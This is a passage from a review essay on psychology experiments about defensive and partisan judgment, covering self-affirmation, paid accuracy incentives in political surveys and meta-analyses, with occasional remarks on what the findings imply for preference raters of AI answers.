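Steele argues that the exercise works by reducing the threat to the self. This fits the finding that affirmed smokers found the pictures more alarming, because someone who feels secure can more easily admit that her lungs are in danger. If he is right, people should feel better about themselves after the exercise, and those who feel better should be less biased. In the abortion experiment, affirmed students reported slightly higher self-regard (7.15 against 6.79 on a nine-point scale, a borderline difference), and students with higher self-regard favoured their own debater less (r = −0.31). Mood showed no such link, which counts against the idea that the exercise just puts people in a generous mood. But the researchers measured self-regard after the ratings, so some students may have felt good about themselves because they had just been fair.

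*Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat* (2015) proposes a related account. When something threatens one part of a person's identity, that part dominates how they see themselves, and the affirmation exercise brings the other parts back to mind. If so, affirmed people should feel less defined by the threatened part but consider it just as important, and the experiments found both. This result is evidence against a possibility raised by Cohen and colleagues, that affirmation makes the belief itself seem trivial. *Self-Affirmation* (2013), a review, argues that this broader perspective could explain why the exercise has worked on such different problems.

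Affirmed people may also notice their mistakes more. *Preserving Integrity in the Face of Performance Threat* reports an experiment that recorded electrical activity in people's brains during a task. The error-related negativity, a signal that appears just after a mistake, was larger in people who had affirmed themselves, and they also performed better. If affirmation works this way, affirmed people should react more strongly to bad news, not more calmly, and the coffee drinkers fit this well. But noticing a mistake on a laboratory task is very different from admitting that one has been wrong about abortion.

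Crocker, Niiya and Mischkowski (2008), in *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, suggest that writing about an important value reduces defensiveness by bringing up warm feelings towards other people, an explanation that has less to do with the self. On a simple reading, an essay about friendship should then work better than one about athletics. Cohen and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on which quality a student chose, but they had so few students per quality that they could easily have missed a difference.

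### The conditions it seems to need

*When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) reports four experiments suggesting that affirmation may work only if it comes before a person has started to respond defensively. Some researchers had thought that the order was irrelevant because people keep going back over a threat. The abortion experiment seems to support them, since students did the exercise after reading the debate. But the students hadn't yet rated the debaters, so they may not have settled on a defence. The safest order is to give people the exercise first, then the evidence, and then ask for their rating. This matches the finding that accountability has to come before the evidence.

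The affirmed value should also be unrelated to the threat. Clayton Critcher, who helped develop the account based on perspective, says that affirmations work when they come from a different domain, and that experiments have confirmed this. Cohen and colleagues left religion off their list for this reason. If a conservative writes about what conservatism means to him before reading an attack on the death penalty, the writing reminds him of what he stands to lose.

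The exercise has little effect on people who are not threatened. Sherman and colleagues showed this with 91 participants on the commuter train to San Francisco, some of whom were going to a Giants baseball game. Everyone read an article arguing that baseball should not celebrate the team's star, Barry Bonds, if he broke the home-run record, because of his alleged steroid use. On a nine-point measure of openness to the article, committed Giants fans scored about 3.4 in the control group and about 5.2 if they had written about their top value. For passengers who cared little about the team, the scores were 4.8 and 5.0. A review by Harris and Epton (2009) found the same pattern in health research, where the exercise makes people, especially those most at risk, more accepting of unwelcome information about risks.

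This condition would limit the method's usefulness if it were applied widely, for instance to preference raters. Most of what raters read doesn't threaten anyone, so any benefit would be confined to a small share of their judgments.

### When people know what the exercise is for

A third group on the train wrote the same essay as the affirmed passengers, but under a printed statement that the activity was designed to make them feel better about themselves and raise their self-esteem. Committed fans in this group scored about 4.5, roughly midway between the other two groups. Within the ordinary affirmation group, committed fans were more open to the article only if they thought the exercise hadn't influenced them.

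Sherman and colleagues compare this to the effect of weather on reported happiness. People interviewed by phone say they are happier on sunny days, but not if the interviewer first asks what the weather is like. Once people notice an influence that seems irrelevant, they correct for it.

In a further test of the idea, 83 students estimated their own risk of things like heart disease and that of an average student. Most people think they are safer than average. This bias was 0.83 on the researchers' scale for students who did no self-affirmation exercise, 0.49 for those who first filled in a questionnaire about their most important value, and 1.04 for those who filled in the same questionnaire after learning that the study was about how it might affect health beliefs.

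The evidence is weaker than it sounds. On the train, the passengers who knew the purpose didn't differ reliably from either of the other groups. In the health experiment, the main test pooled four groups into two, and the direct comparison between informed and uninformed students, calculated from the published averages and errors, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also collected the data in two batches, in 2003 and 2008. Still, the results all point the same way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, because a person can do it once without suspecting its purpose but probably not every week.

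### Cases where it backfired

Self-affirmation sometimes makes things worse. In one of the experiments in Cohen et al.'s (2007) study of negotiation, affirmation left people less open-minded. Sherman and colleagues cite this result along with work by Pablo Briñol's group, in which affirmed people processed information less thoroughly. A likely reason is that affirmation also makes people more confident in their opinions. When people face a threat, the relief that affirmation brings may outweigh the extra confidence, but without a threat there is no relief to offset it.

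Alcohol Change UK's *Self-Affirmation-Based Enhancement of Risks/Harms-Feedback (SABER-F)* (2017) describes a project by researchers at University College London and the University of Sussex, who were developing an online programme for heavy drinkers. Men who self-affirmed were somewhat less defensive about information on the harms of alcohol, while women who did so became less inclined to cut down, and neither group drank any less.

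The differences between men and women are more likely to reflect chance than gender, because they come from two small studies with opposite patterns. In one, the exercise seemed to work on men and not women. In the praise experiment on the death penalty, women found the report more convincing when affirmed (4.93 against 3.82), while men rated it about the same either way (4.47 against 4.44). Self-esteem is a more plausible source of variation, but *Understanding self-affirmation effects* (2021) points out that theorists disagree about the direction of its effect. People with low self-esteem might gain most because they have fewer comforting thoughts to fall back on, or gain least because they struggle to think of anything affirming to write.

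### How much weight the experiments can bear

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, any difference between the groups is due to either the exercise or chance. Small samples make chance differences more likely, and they also distort the size of real effects. With 40 people in each of two groups, as in the praise experiment, a difference is significant only if it is at least 0.45 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, which is about what researchers later found when they pooled health studies, an experiment of that size would detect it about one time in seven, and the estimate would then be more than twice the true effect. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 400 people in each group.

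Apart from the one measure that didn't work, the effects in the table are between 0.46 and 0.67, which is the range this problem would produce. The measures also varied. Affirmation changed opinions of a report in one experiment, attitudes in the next and ratings of a friendly debater in the third, and each time the researchers had a reasonable explanation. With explanations this flexible, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory. Many of the supportive studies also come from a small group of collaborators. Cohen worked with Steele on the 2000 paper and with Sherman on the 2009 one. The caffeine experiment is useful partly because it comes from outside that group. Later studies with far larger samples often found no effect in politics and in schools.

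The death penalty reports were invented, and Cohen and colleagues wrote them to be as persuasive as possible. Students who accepted them more readily were less defensive, but they weren't more accurate. An affirmed person might be weighing evidence more fairly or just accepting it uncritically. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give people both strong and weak evidence against their views and see whether affirmation raised only the ratings of the strong evidence. The death penalty experiments used only strong evidence. The abortion debate comes closer to a test of fairness, since affirmed students were more critical of their own side, which is hard to explain as general agreeableness.

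Nearly all of these ratings came within minutes of the exercise, but Sherman and Hartson summarise a few health studies that followed people for longer. After a video about the risk of sexually transmitted diseases, 50% of affirmed students bought condoms when the researchers offered them for sale, against 25% of the others. In two other health studies, affirmation had no effect on whether people accepted the risk or planned to get checked. In a study of women who read a leaflet linking alcohol to breast cancer, the heavy drinkers who had done the exercise saw themselves as more at risk and planned to drink less. They still felt that way a month later, but they were drinking as much as the women who hadn't done it.

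## Survey experiments that pay for accurate answers

An accuracy incentive makes a biased answer cost money but leaves the person's reasons for giving it in place. Most of the experiments come from political science, where researchers wanted to explain survey results like one described in *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015). In 1988, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, mostly under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

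Gaps this wide are unusual. Bullock and Lenz (2019) review the evidence in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* and find that the parties typically differ by about 12 to 15% on factual questions. But even a modest gap has two possible explanations. The Democrats surveyed in 1988 may have believed that unemployment had risen, or they may have known that it had not and declined to give Reagan the credit, which is called expressive responding. Researchers paid respondents for correct answers to distinguish between these explanations.

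### The two founding studies

Prior and colleagues ran their test in the autumn of 2004 and the spring of 2008, while George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. Each time, they asked a nationally representative sample of Americans five questions about economic figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. The first survey had 618 respondents and the second had 1,511. Respondents had about a minute for each question, which left little time to look anything up.

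A randomly chosen group in 2004 earned $1 for each correct answer, and a group in 2008 earned $2. Another group in 2008 earned nothing extra but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that they would see their score at the end. They also read a request in red letters to be as accurate as possible, because accurate answers would be more useful to the researchers.

The researchers called an error congenial if it favored the person's own party and uncongenial if it favored the other one. For example, a Democrat who overestimated unemployment under Bush made a congenial error. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones.

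| Group | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, no incentive | 39.6 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 11.5 |
| Both years, paid | 34.8 | 36.5 | 28.7 | 6.1 |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3 | 33.2 | 28.4 | 9.9 |
| 2008, paid $2 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 3.8 |
| 2008, appeal only | 34.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 |

Payment removed almost half of the bias across the two surveys. In 2008 the appeal reduced bias about as much as money did, but it barely changed the share of correct answers because people made fewer flattering errors and more unflattering ones. They seem to have suspected they were biased and adjusted their answers in the other direction without knowing the true figure.

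Prior and colleagues recommend the appeal as a practically free substitute for cash, but their data are too noisy to support that firmly. Each bias figure for 2008 has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the appeal could be several points better or worse than money. They also used one-sided tests, which detect only changes in the expected direction. On the usual two-sided test, the combined effect of payment across both years is just significant, but neither reduction in 2008 is significant by itself.

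Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Among unpaid people, those who knew more were more biased, and incentives removed this pattern. This fits the idea that informed partisans had been holding back facts they knew, since people who don't know the facts can't hold them back.

The table leaves out the half of the 2008 sample who saw questions that named President Bush. The incentives had about half as much effect on these people, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

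Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, reached a similar result with different questions and samples. Their first experiment, part of a large online election survey in 2008, rewarded each correct answer with a lottery entry worth about 17 cents on average, by Bullock and Lenz's account. The second, in 2012, paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, between 10 cents and $1 per correct answer. The questions covered the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Prior and colleagues, payment reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. That figure is not strictly comparable with Prior and colleagues' own, because Bullock's team dropped the questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans had agreed.

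### What a loyal answer is worth

Bullock's second experiment also paid some people for answering "don't know". To see why, suppose that a question has five possible answers, that a correct one earns $1, and that the respondent gets satisfaction worth $0.10 to her from the answer that flatters her party.

Payment works well when a respondent knows the truth and it is unflattering to her party. Without payment, she gives the loyal answer because it brings her ten cents' worth of satisfaction and the truth brings her nothing. Paying her $1 for a correct answer makes the truth worth more to her than the loyal answer.

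If she has no idea, each answer has a 20% chance of winning the $1 prize, so it is worth $0.20 in expected payment. The loyal answer is worth $0.30 because it also gives her satisfaction that she values at $0.10. She therefore gives the loyal answer whether or not there is a payment. A larger prize doesn't change this, since at $100 the loyal answer is worth $20.10 and any other is worth $20. But if the prize is $1 and "don't know" pays more than $0.30, she does best by admitting that she doesn't know.

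Some people have only a weak hunch about the correct answer. If someone thinks an unflattering answer is 35% likely to be right and the loyal one 30% likely, and giving the loyal answer is worth $0.10 to her, she will still choose it when a correct answer pays $1, because it is worth $0.40 to her and the other $0.35. At $3 she will switch, because the loyal answer is worth $1.00 and the other $1.05. In general, she gives up the loyal answer only if another is more likely to be right by a margin greater than the value of loyalty divided by the payment. That margin is 10 percentage points at $1 and about 3 points at $3.

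In a hypothetical survey of 100 supporters of each party, 40 on each side know the answer and 60 have no idea. Without payment, all of them give their party's answer, and the parties appear to disagree completely. With $1 for a correct answer, the 40 who know switch to the truth, the other 60 keep giving their party's answer, and the gap falls by 40%. If "don't know" also pays $0.35, the 60 choose it and the gap disappears. Beliefs are the same in all three cases, and nobody sincerely believes their party's answer, but a researcher who stopped at the $1 payment could easily conclude that most of the disagreement was sincere.

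When Bullock and colleagues paid for "don't know" as well as for correct answers in the second experiment, the partisan gap shrank further, and many people admitted that they didn't know. But if the payment for "don't know" is too large, people who have a useful opinion will choose it too. At $0.60, someone who is 55% sure of the right answer would earn more on average by saying "don't know".

People who don't know the answer may also sincerely choose the one that favors their party. Bullock and Lenz describe a Republican who remembers nothing about inflation in the 1980s but knows that Reagan was a Republican. If he thinks Republicans generally manage the economy well, his best guess is that inflation fell, and a Democrat who knows equally little will sincerely guess the opposite. Paying them for accuracy gives them no reason to guess differently.

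### Judging the news

In four preregistered experiments from 2023, psychologists tested accuracy payments with 3,364 Americans who judged whether news headlines were true. Each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. In earlier testing, Democrats had been more inclined to believe eight of the 16, and Republicans the other eight. Some participants could earn $0.50 for judging at least 13 correctly and $1 for at least 15. To measure bias, the researchers counted the headlines congenial to a participant's own side that the participant judged true, then subtracted the number of uncongenial headlines they judged true.

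In the first experiment, with 462 people, payment reduced this bias by 31%, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31. In the second, the reduction was 27%, but the direct comparison between paid and unpaid groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Payment also reduced the bias in the third experiment, whose sample matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and in the fourth. The gain in accuracy was smaller. In the first experiment, paid participants got 11.0 of the 16 headlines right, compared with 10.4 for unpaid participants, so the average paid participant scored too low to earn a bonus.

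Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, unpaid people judged 38% of these headlines true, and paid people judged 52% true. Across all four experiments, payment raised belief in them by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief in true headlines that favoured a person's own side a little (0.17) and had no reliable effect on false headlines of either kind. Belief rose for each of the eight true headlines and did not fall for any of the false ones.

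Paying for accurate answers raised ratings of true but unwelcome headlines. This is direct evidence about defensive judgment, because people rate such headlines lower than they deserve. In the abortion debate experiment on self-affirmation, by contrast, the reliable effect was that participants rated their own side lower.

The second experiment, with 998 people, also tested payment for something other than accuracy. To imitate the rewards of social media, the researchers offered some participants up to $1 for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like on social media. Others could earn money both for these predictions and for accuracy. The researchers scored how well people told true from false by subtracting the number of false headlines they judged true from the number of true headlines they judged true.

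| Paid for | Score (maximum 8) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Accuracy | 3.01 |
| Predicting own side's approval | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

People offered both payments did reliably worse than those paid only for accuracy, and not reliably better than those offered neither payment. Thinking about what allies would like seems to have removed much of the benefit of the accuracy payment. Predicting approval also made people more willing to share headlines that suited their side, whether true or false. Preference raters could be in a similar position if they are told to judge which answer a user would like, although nobody in this experiment rated AI answers.

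In the fourth experiment, with 983 people, the researchers tried an appeal without money. People in this group read that most people value accuracy and that sharing inaccurate news harms a person's reputation, and were told they would get feedback on their score. They judged 44% of the other side's true headlines to be true, compared with 35% for people who got neither money nor the appeal and 49% for people who were paid. The appeal did not reliably improve overall accuracy or reduce partisan bias. The appeal in the 2008 economic survey had better results.

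Payment also narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. Unpaid liberals got 10.9 headlines right and unpaid conservatives 9.3, while paid conservatives got 10.1. The researchers describe this as closing about half of the gap, but that compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Paid liberals improved too, so the gap would have closed by less with both groups paid.

### Claims that nobody has seen before

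Someone who says that unemployment rose under a president they dislike may well have heard the real figure. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that payment should do much less when the claim is new, because people have no known answer to report instead. They took 20 findings from academic journals that most people would not know and that suited either liberals or conservatives. They wrote each up as a tweet-length message, reversing half of them so that they contradicted the evidence. Participants shared the messages they thought were true and discarded the rest.

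The first study had 350 workers from Mechanical Turk. Those who were paid gained $0.10 for each correct decision and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. The second study had 402 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and both amounts were $1.50. The table shows the percentage of messages that participants judged true.

| Message | Study 1, flat fee | Study 1, $0.10 | Study 2, flat fee | Study 2, $1.50 |
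|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, suits own side | 68.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| True, suits other side | 40.0 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| False, suits own side | 52.1 | 41.8 | 51.2 | 44.8 |
| False, suits other side | 26.2 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Payment reduced partisan bias by about 34% in the first study and 22% in the second, even though the second offered 15 times as much. Stein and colleagues estimate that the remaining bias cost participants in the second study an average of 57% of their bonus, or $7.20.

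The worked example above leaves open the possibility that these people had no idea which messages were true and chose out of loyalty. The third study, with 592 people, tested this by varying how much people gained for sharing a true message and lost for sharing a false one. Discarding a message always paid nothing. In one group, sharing a true message earned $1.50 and sharing a false one lost $0.50, so sharing was worthwhile for anyone who thought the message more than 25% likely to be true. In another group, the gain was $0.50 and the loss $1.50, which raised the threshold to 75%. In a third group, both amounts were $1.50, and the threshold was 50%.

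Payment reduced partisan bias by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones in the group with the 75% threshold, compared with 27% and 36% in the group with the 25% threshold. In the 75% group, someone who had no idea whether a message was true would expect to lose $0.50 by sharing it. Bias should therefore have largely vanished there if people were guessing and loyalty was worth only a few cents to them. Stein and colleagues conclude that people were confident in many of their mistakes. The slightly larger reductions in the 75% group suggest that a few of the biased answers were guesses, but most people were sure enough of their answers to risk money on them.

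The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar claims holds in the comparison with the economic surveys, where payment removed about half of the bias, but the 2023 experiments weaken it. Their headlines had all appeared in public before, yet payment removed 31% and 27% of the bias in the first two experiments, about the same share as Stein and colleagues found. Many participants had probably never seen those headlines and had to judge how plausible they sounded. Whether the person answering remembers the relevant fact may matter more than whether it has been published.

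Payment also affected responses to false claims differently in the two sets of experiments. It did not change belief in false headlines, but in Stein's studies it made people less willing to accept false messages that suited their own side. This may be because a wrong answer cost participants money in Stein's studies, while in the headline experiments it only made a bonus less likely.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the journal findings may be wrong or out of date. One message, about a fall in the number of undocumented migrants, was no longer true. Such errors don't affect their measure of bias, which compares how liberals and conservatives answered the same message, whether or not it was true, but they do undermine the estimate of lost earnings.

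Preference raters probably see many claims of this second type, because an AI answer can be about anything. If so, the surveys about unemployment are a poor guide to how payment would affect raters, and a reduction of a fifth to a third is more realistic. This is an inference from how people judged short political messages.

### Advice from the other party

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, used much higher stakes and found that payment had no detectable effect on partisan bias. They recruited 3,206 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate ten nonpolitical headlines, including one reporting a cardiologist's view that nobody should follow the keto diet. Participants rated how true each headline was from 1 to 7, saw an adviser's rating, and then rated it again. The adviser was either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for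 Donald Trump. The advice was always the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so copying it was the best strategy.

Some participants could earn up to $0.01 for their final rating, and others up to $10. At the higher level, a rating that missed the truth by one point earned $8, and one that missed by two earned $2. Zhang and Rand reasoned that if people disliked agreeing with an opponent, $10 should overcome the dislike, and the gap between the two advisers should narrow. If people sincerely thought the opponent was a worse judge, the money should not change the gap, because it gives them no new information about the adviser.

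Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans treated both advisers alike. The $10 payment didn't reliably narrow the Democrats' gap, although Zhang and Rand had expected it to.

Participants were then asked which party's members had done better at rating the headlines. Democrats tended to favour their own side, and did so equally whether an accurate answer was worth $0.01 or $10, although the two groups in the study had done about equally well. Information about performance did change participants' answers. When they learned that one party's members had been more accurate in 17 of 20 comparisons, those who heard that the other party had done better moved about 19 percentage points towards it, and those who heard that their own party had done better moved about 12 points towards their own.

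Every participant could earn something for accuracy, so the experiment can't show what people would have done with no payment at all. Zhang and Rand think this is a minor problem, since a prejudice that one cent can overcome can't be very strong. They also admit that $10 might be too little, and that wishful thinking may have helped form the Democrats' low opinion of Republicans, even if they now hold it sincerely.

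### Inflation forecasts around the 2024 election

In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report the most favourable recent result for payment. They asked Americans on Prolific to forecast inflation over the following year, surveying 1,000 people in September 2024, when Biden was president, and 1,017 in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office. About half of the second group had also been in the first.

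All participants received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later. The second payment was a fixed $4 for some participants, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came to the actual inflation rate. This method can be used even when nobody knows the right answer at the time of the survey, as long as it becomes known later.

| Forecast of inflation (%) | Democrats, mean | Republicans, mean | Democrats, median | Republicans, median |
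|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, not paid for accuracy | 2.14 | 7.26 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| September 2024, paid for accuracy | 0.16 | 2.37 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| March 2025, not paid for accuracy | 14.90 | −1.59 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| March 2025, paid for accuracy | 6.32 | −0.55 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In both waves, people whose party was out of power forecast higher inflation, and they responded most to payment. Rholes and Wabitsch measured the disagreement between the parties by how far, on average, one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. Payment cut that distance by 75% before the election and 66% after it. They attribute most of the partisan gap to what economists call cheap talk, answers that have no consequences for the person giving them and so need not reflect belief.

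Payment had a smaller effect on the medians, which extreme answers hardly change. In March 2025 it narrowed the gap between the median Democratic and Republican forecasts from 3.2 points to 2.0, a reduction of 38%. Much of the larger effect on the averages must therefore come from people who stopped giving extreme forecasts. Such forecasts may be protests against the president or careless answers, and payment discourages both. Payment also lowered the average forecast of independents from 8.44% to 3.41% in September 2024, but it did not lower their average in the second wave. Rholes and Wabitsch suggest that independents may share some economic views with Republicans.

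Participants also saw the Federal Reserve's own inflation projections and then made a second forecast. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans seemed to learn differently from the projections. Payment largely removed this difference because Democrats revised their forecasts less. They probably had less to revise, since payment had made their first forecasts less extreme. If a person's first answer is partly a protest, researchers measuring how people respond to evidence can mistake the end of the protest for learning.

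### Does payment change beliefs or reveal them?

Prior and colleagues took their result as evidence that many partisans can "acknowledge inconvenient truths" when they have a reason to. Bullock and colleagues similarly concluded that the gulf between the parties may be more illusory than real. Stein and colleagues, and Zhang and Rand, found that payments hardly narrowed the partisan gaps and concluded that people meant what they said. The researchers disagree partly because they asked different questions and partly because they differ over what a shrinking gap can prove.

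Bullock and Lenz point out that payment may reduce two kinds of bias at once. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Barack Obama may still say that it rose, which Bullock and Lenz call cheerleading. Another Republican may not know the answer, search his memory, recall only a factory that closed, and sincerely conclude that unemployment rose. If payment makes him search longer, he may remember some better news and change his mind. Payment can therefore improve both men's answers while changing only the second man's belief. The second kind of bias resembles the process Kunda describes, in which people build a case for the conclusion they want.

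The finding that incentives worked only on the politically informed fits both cheerleading and extra effort, because informed people have more to find when they search their memories for longer. The headline experiments offer some evidence for extra effort, since paid people spent slightly longer on each headline. They also offer some evidence against simple cheerleading. Partisans who endorse false headlines they know to be false should stop when paid, but payment didn't reduce belief in false headlines that suited people's own side.

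A third possibility is that paid people report what they expect the payer to count as correct. A conservative who distrusts fact-checkers can still guess what they would say, and payment then moves the answer away from the person's belief. In the headline experiments, few participants admitted to doing this, and the appeal without money had an effect even though it gave people nothing to gain by guessing the fact-checkers' answers. Stein and colleagues accept that their participants may have guessed what social scientists believe, so they treat the remaining gap as a lower bound on the real difference in beliefs.

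The evidence that payment reveals knowledge people already have is stronger than the evidence that it gives them new beliefs. Payment did little to improve the answers of people with no relevant knowledge in the economic surveys, and people who were sure of a new but false claim mostly stayed sure even when offered $1.50. Kunda's older explanation, that incentives fail when people have no better way of reasoning to switch to, fits the second group well. But extra effort probably accounts for part of the gain in accuracy on headlines, and none of these experiments measures how large that part is.

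Several designs can narrow the possible explanations. Bullock and colleagues showed that paying for "don't know" separates ignorance from conviction. Raising the payment helps separate loyalty from conviction, because it makes loyal answers relatively less attractive but not sincere ones. Stein and colleagues found that a payment 15 times as large had no larger effect, which is evidence against loyalty as the main reason for the answers that payment didn't change. Researchers can measure how sure people are by using uneven rewards for the two kinds of error. Giving people new information, as Zhang and Rand did, shows whether they will abandon a belief when they have a reason to.

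None of these results shows whether payment makes people think harder or only stops them from giving answers they don't believe, since even a small payment may be enough to do either. Researchers could test this by varying when they announce the payment. In Tetlock's murder trial experiment, accountability improved judgment only if people knew about it before they read the evidence. If payment works by making people read more carefully, it should likewise fail when people hear of it after reading. If it only stops insincere answers, a late announcement should work just as well. The headline and message studies announced the payment before people saw the material, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

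A second approach is to ask the same people again some weeks later without payment. Those who changed their minds should repeat the new answer, while those who were only avoiding a loss should return to the loyal one. The result matters to anyone who pays preference raters on only some of their tasks. Some of the benefit may carry over to the unpaid tasks if payment changes how people think, but the old answers should return there if payment only makes loyal answers cost money.

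## Meta-analyses and studies run by many teams

Most of the laboratory evidence on accountability and self-affirmation comes from experiments with 20 to 40 people in each group, which is too few to measure a modest effect precisely. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to get a more precise estimate. The analyst converts each result to a common unit, usually d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Together, ten experiments with 80 people each are about as precise as one with 800. The analyst can assume that every study measures the same true effect (a fixed-effect model) or that the effect varies between studies (a random-effects model). The random-effects model usually gives a wider margin of error.

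Pooling studies reduces chance error but can't correct for a biased selection of studies. If an exercise has a true effect of 0.2, experiments with 40 people in each group find a significant benefit only when they overestimate the effect. If journals publish only those results, pooling 20 of them gives an interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.66, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

Averaging different outcomes together can also mislead. If a self-affirmation exercise changes how people rate a warning about smoking but not whether they smoke, a single average understates the effect on ratings and overstates the effect on smoking.

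### Choosing what to read

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that tested defence motivation against accuracy motivation. It pooled 91 studies, with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people took a position or made a decision, then saw a list of article titles or abstracts, half of them supporting their position, and chose which to read. Choosing what to read is closely related to defensive judgment, but a person who picks an opposing article may still judge it defensively, and Hart and colleagues left out studies of how people interpreted what they read.

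On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views by d = 0.36 (0.38 in the random-effects model). Hart and colleagues translate this into odds of nearly two to one, or about 66 choices of agreeing information in every 100. The groups differed far more than chance would explain. One group of smokers preferred agreeing information by d = 3.32, while a group in another study preferred opposing information by d = 1.50.

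Hart and colleagues then compared groups according to conditions that should strengthen either motive.

| Condition | Preference for agreeing information (d) | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to lasting values, such as abortion | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue not tied to them | 0.24 | 180 |
| High-quality opposing information on offer | 0.40 | 173 |
| Low-quality opposing information on offer | 0.01 | 23 |
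| Outcome matters to the person | 0.39 | 102 |
| Outcome doesn't matter to the person | 0.35 | 198 |
| Agreeing information more useful for the task | 0.54 | 17 |
| Both equally useful, or no task | 0.38 | 272 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 | 11 |

The first four rows support defence motivation. People had a stronger preference for information they agreed with when the issue touched their values, and they avoided opposing information mainly when it came from a good source and might therefore be right. Readers who wanted to be accurate would instead seek out experts who disagreed with them. Closed-minded people also had a stronger preference for agreeable information (0.69 against 0.11 for open-minded people), though each figure comes from only six groups.

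Of the variables related to accuracy motivation, only usefulness worked as predicted. When opposing information was more useful for a task in the session, such as preparing for a debate, the preference for agreeing information reversed. Having something at stake did not weaken the preference. The fixed-effect model showed no difference, and the random-effects model showed a larger preference among people with more at stake (0.48 against 0.33), but this difference disappeared after adjusting for how closely the issue touched people's values. In an experiment by Lowe and Steiner, people who had made a final choice between possible dates looked for unwelcome information if they really expected to go on the date (−0.53) and for agreeing information if they didn't (0.28). Across all the studies that varied the stakes, though, the preference was 0.22 with high stakes and 0.28 with low stakes, a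 difference that could easily be due to chance.

Whether the usefulness result shows accuracy motivation at all is also debatable. A debater who studies the other side's arguments to rebut them wants to win, and may not care whether she is wrong. Hart and colleagues also count it as accuracy motivation when people who must write an essay defending their own view choose articles that support it. The result shows that people read what their task calls for, which is different from wanting to be right, though it is encouraging for anyone who can design the task.

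This meta-analysis doesn't test accountability or payment separately. Hart and colleagues classed a prize for a correct choice as one kind of personal stake, along with career choices and the risk of cancer from smoking. They classed the expectation of having to justify one's opinion to an audience as a sign of strong commitment, which they treated as a source of defensive motivation. People with strong commitment had a larger preference for information that agreed with their views (0.43, against 0.24 for moderate and 0.15 for weak commitment, in studies that compared them). The strong commitment category also includes people who had spent a lot of effort on a decision or had been thinking about their own death, so this result can't show that accountability makes people more defensive. But the classification fits Tetlock's finding that people who commit themselves before they think then look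 for reasons why they were right. In most of these studies, people had already taken a position when they chose what to read.

Hart and colleagues saw no sign of publication bias in their funnel plot, a chart of each study's effect against its size. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap where those with disappointing results belong would suggest that they went unpublished. The seven groups from dissertations and theses even showed a larger preference than those from journal articles (1.00 against 0.35). However, only 15 of the 300 groups came from dissertations, theses or other unpublished documents, and judging a funnel plot by eye is a weak test when effects vary this much.

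### Five decades of accountability experiments

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), by Marija Aleksovska and two colleagues at Utrecht University, is the broadest survey of accountability research. For this systematic review, they searched the literature by fixed rules and sorted the findings by theme. They looked for effects on decisions, behaviour and outcomes, and for differences between kinds of accountability. According to the supplement, they screened 6,559 records from five databases and other reviews, and kept 211 articles reporting 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016.

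They found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but also harmful ones. Whether it helped or harmed depended on its type, much as Lerner and Tetlock had argued from a smaller body of work. The disagreement shows even in the experiments' titles. One refers to "paradoxical effects" of incentives, feedback and justification on accounting decisions, and another is a question about whether accountability is a double-edged sword in preventing fraud.

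Aleksovska and colleagues also use the word "mixed" in a conference abstract, *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research*, to describe the reported effects of the accountability systems that governments have built for public bodies. Those systems involve audits, targets and sanctions as well as explanations to a listener, so we can learn little from them about whether a student thinks harder before a conversation. Aleksovska and colleagues also warn that findings from the behavioural experiments don't always carry over to public administration, and the same caution applies to extending those findings to raters.

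The review's tally of findings doesn't show how large the benefit is, or how often an experiment of a given size should have found one. Its search covered journal articles, books and conference papers, so it would have missed failed experiments that researchers never wrote up. Many of the experiments concern auditors, negotiators and shoppers, who may have no cherished belief to protect. The same project's *Research resources* page has a searchable database of the effects in all 266 experiments. Somebody could use it to find and count the studies in which people answered to an unknown audience about a belief they already held.

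### Health warnings

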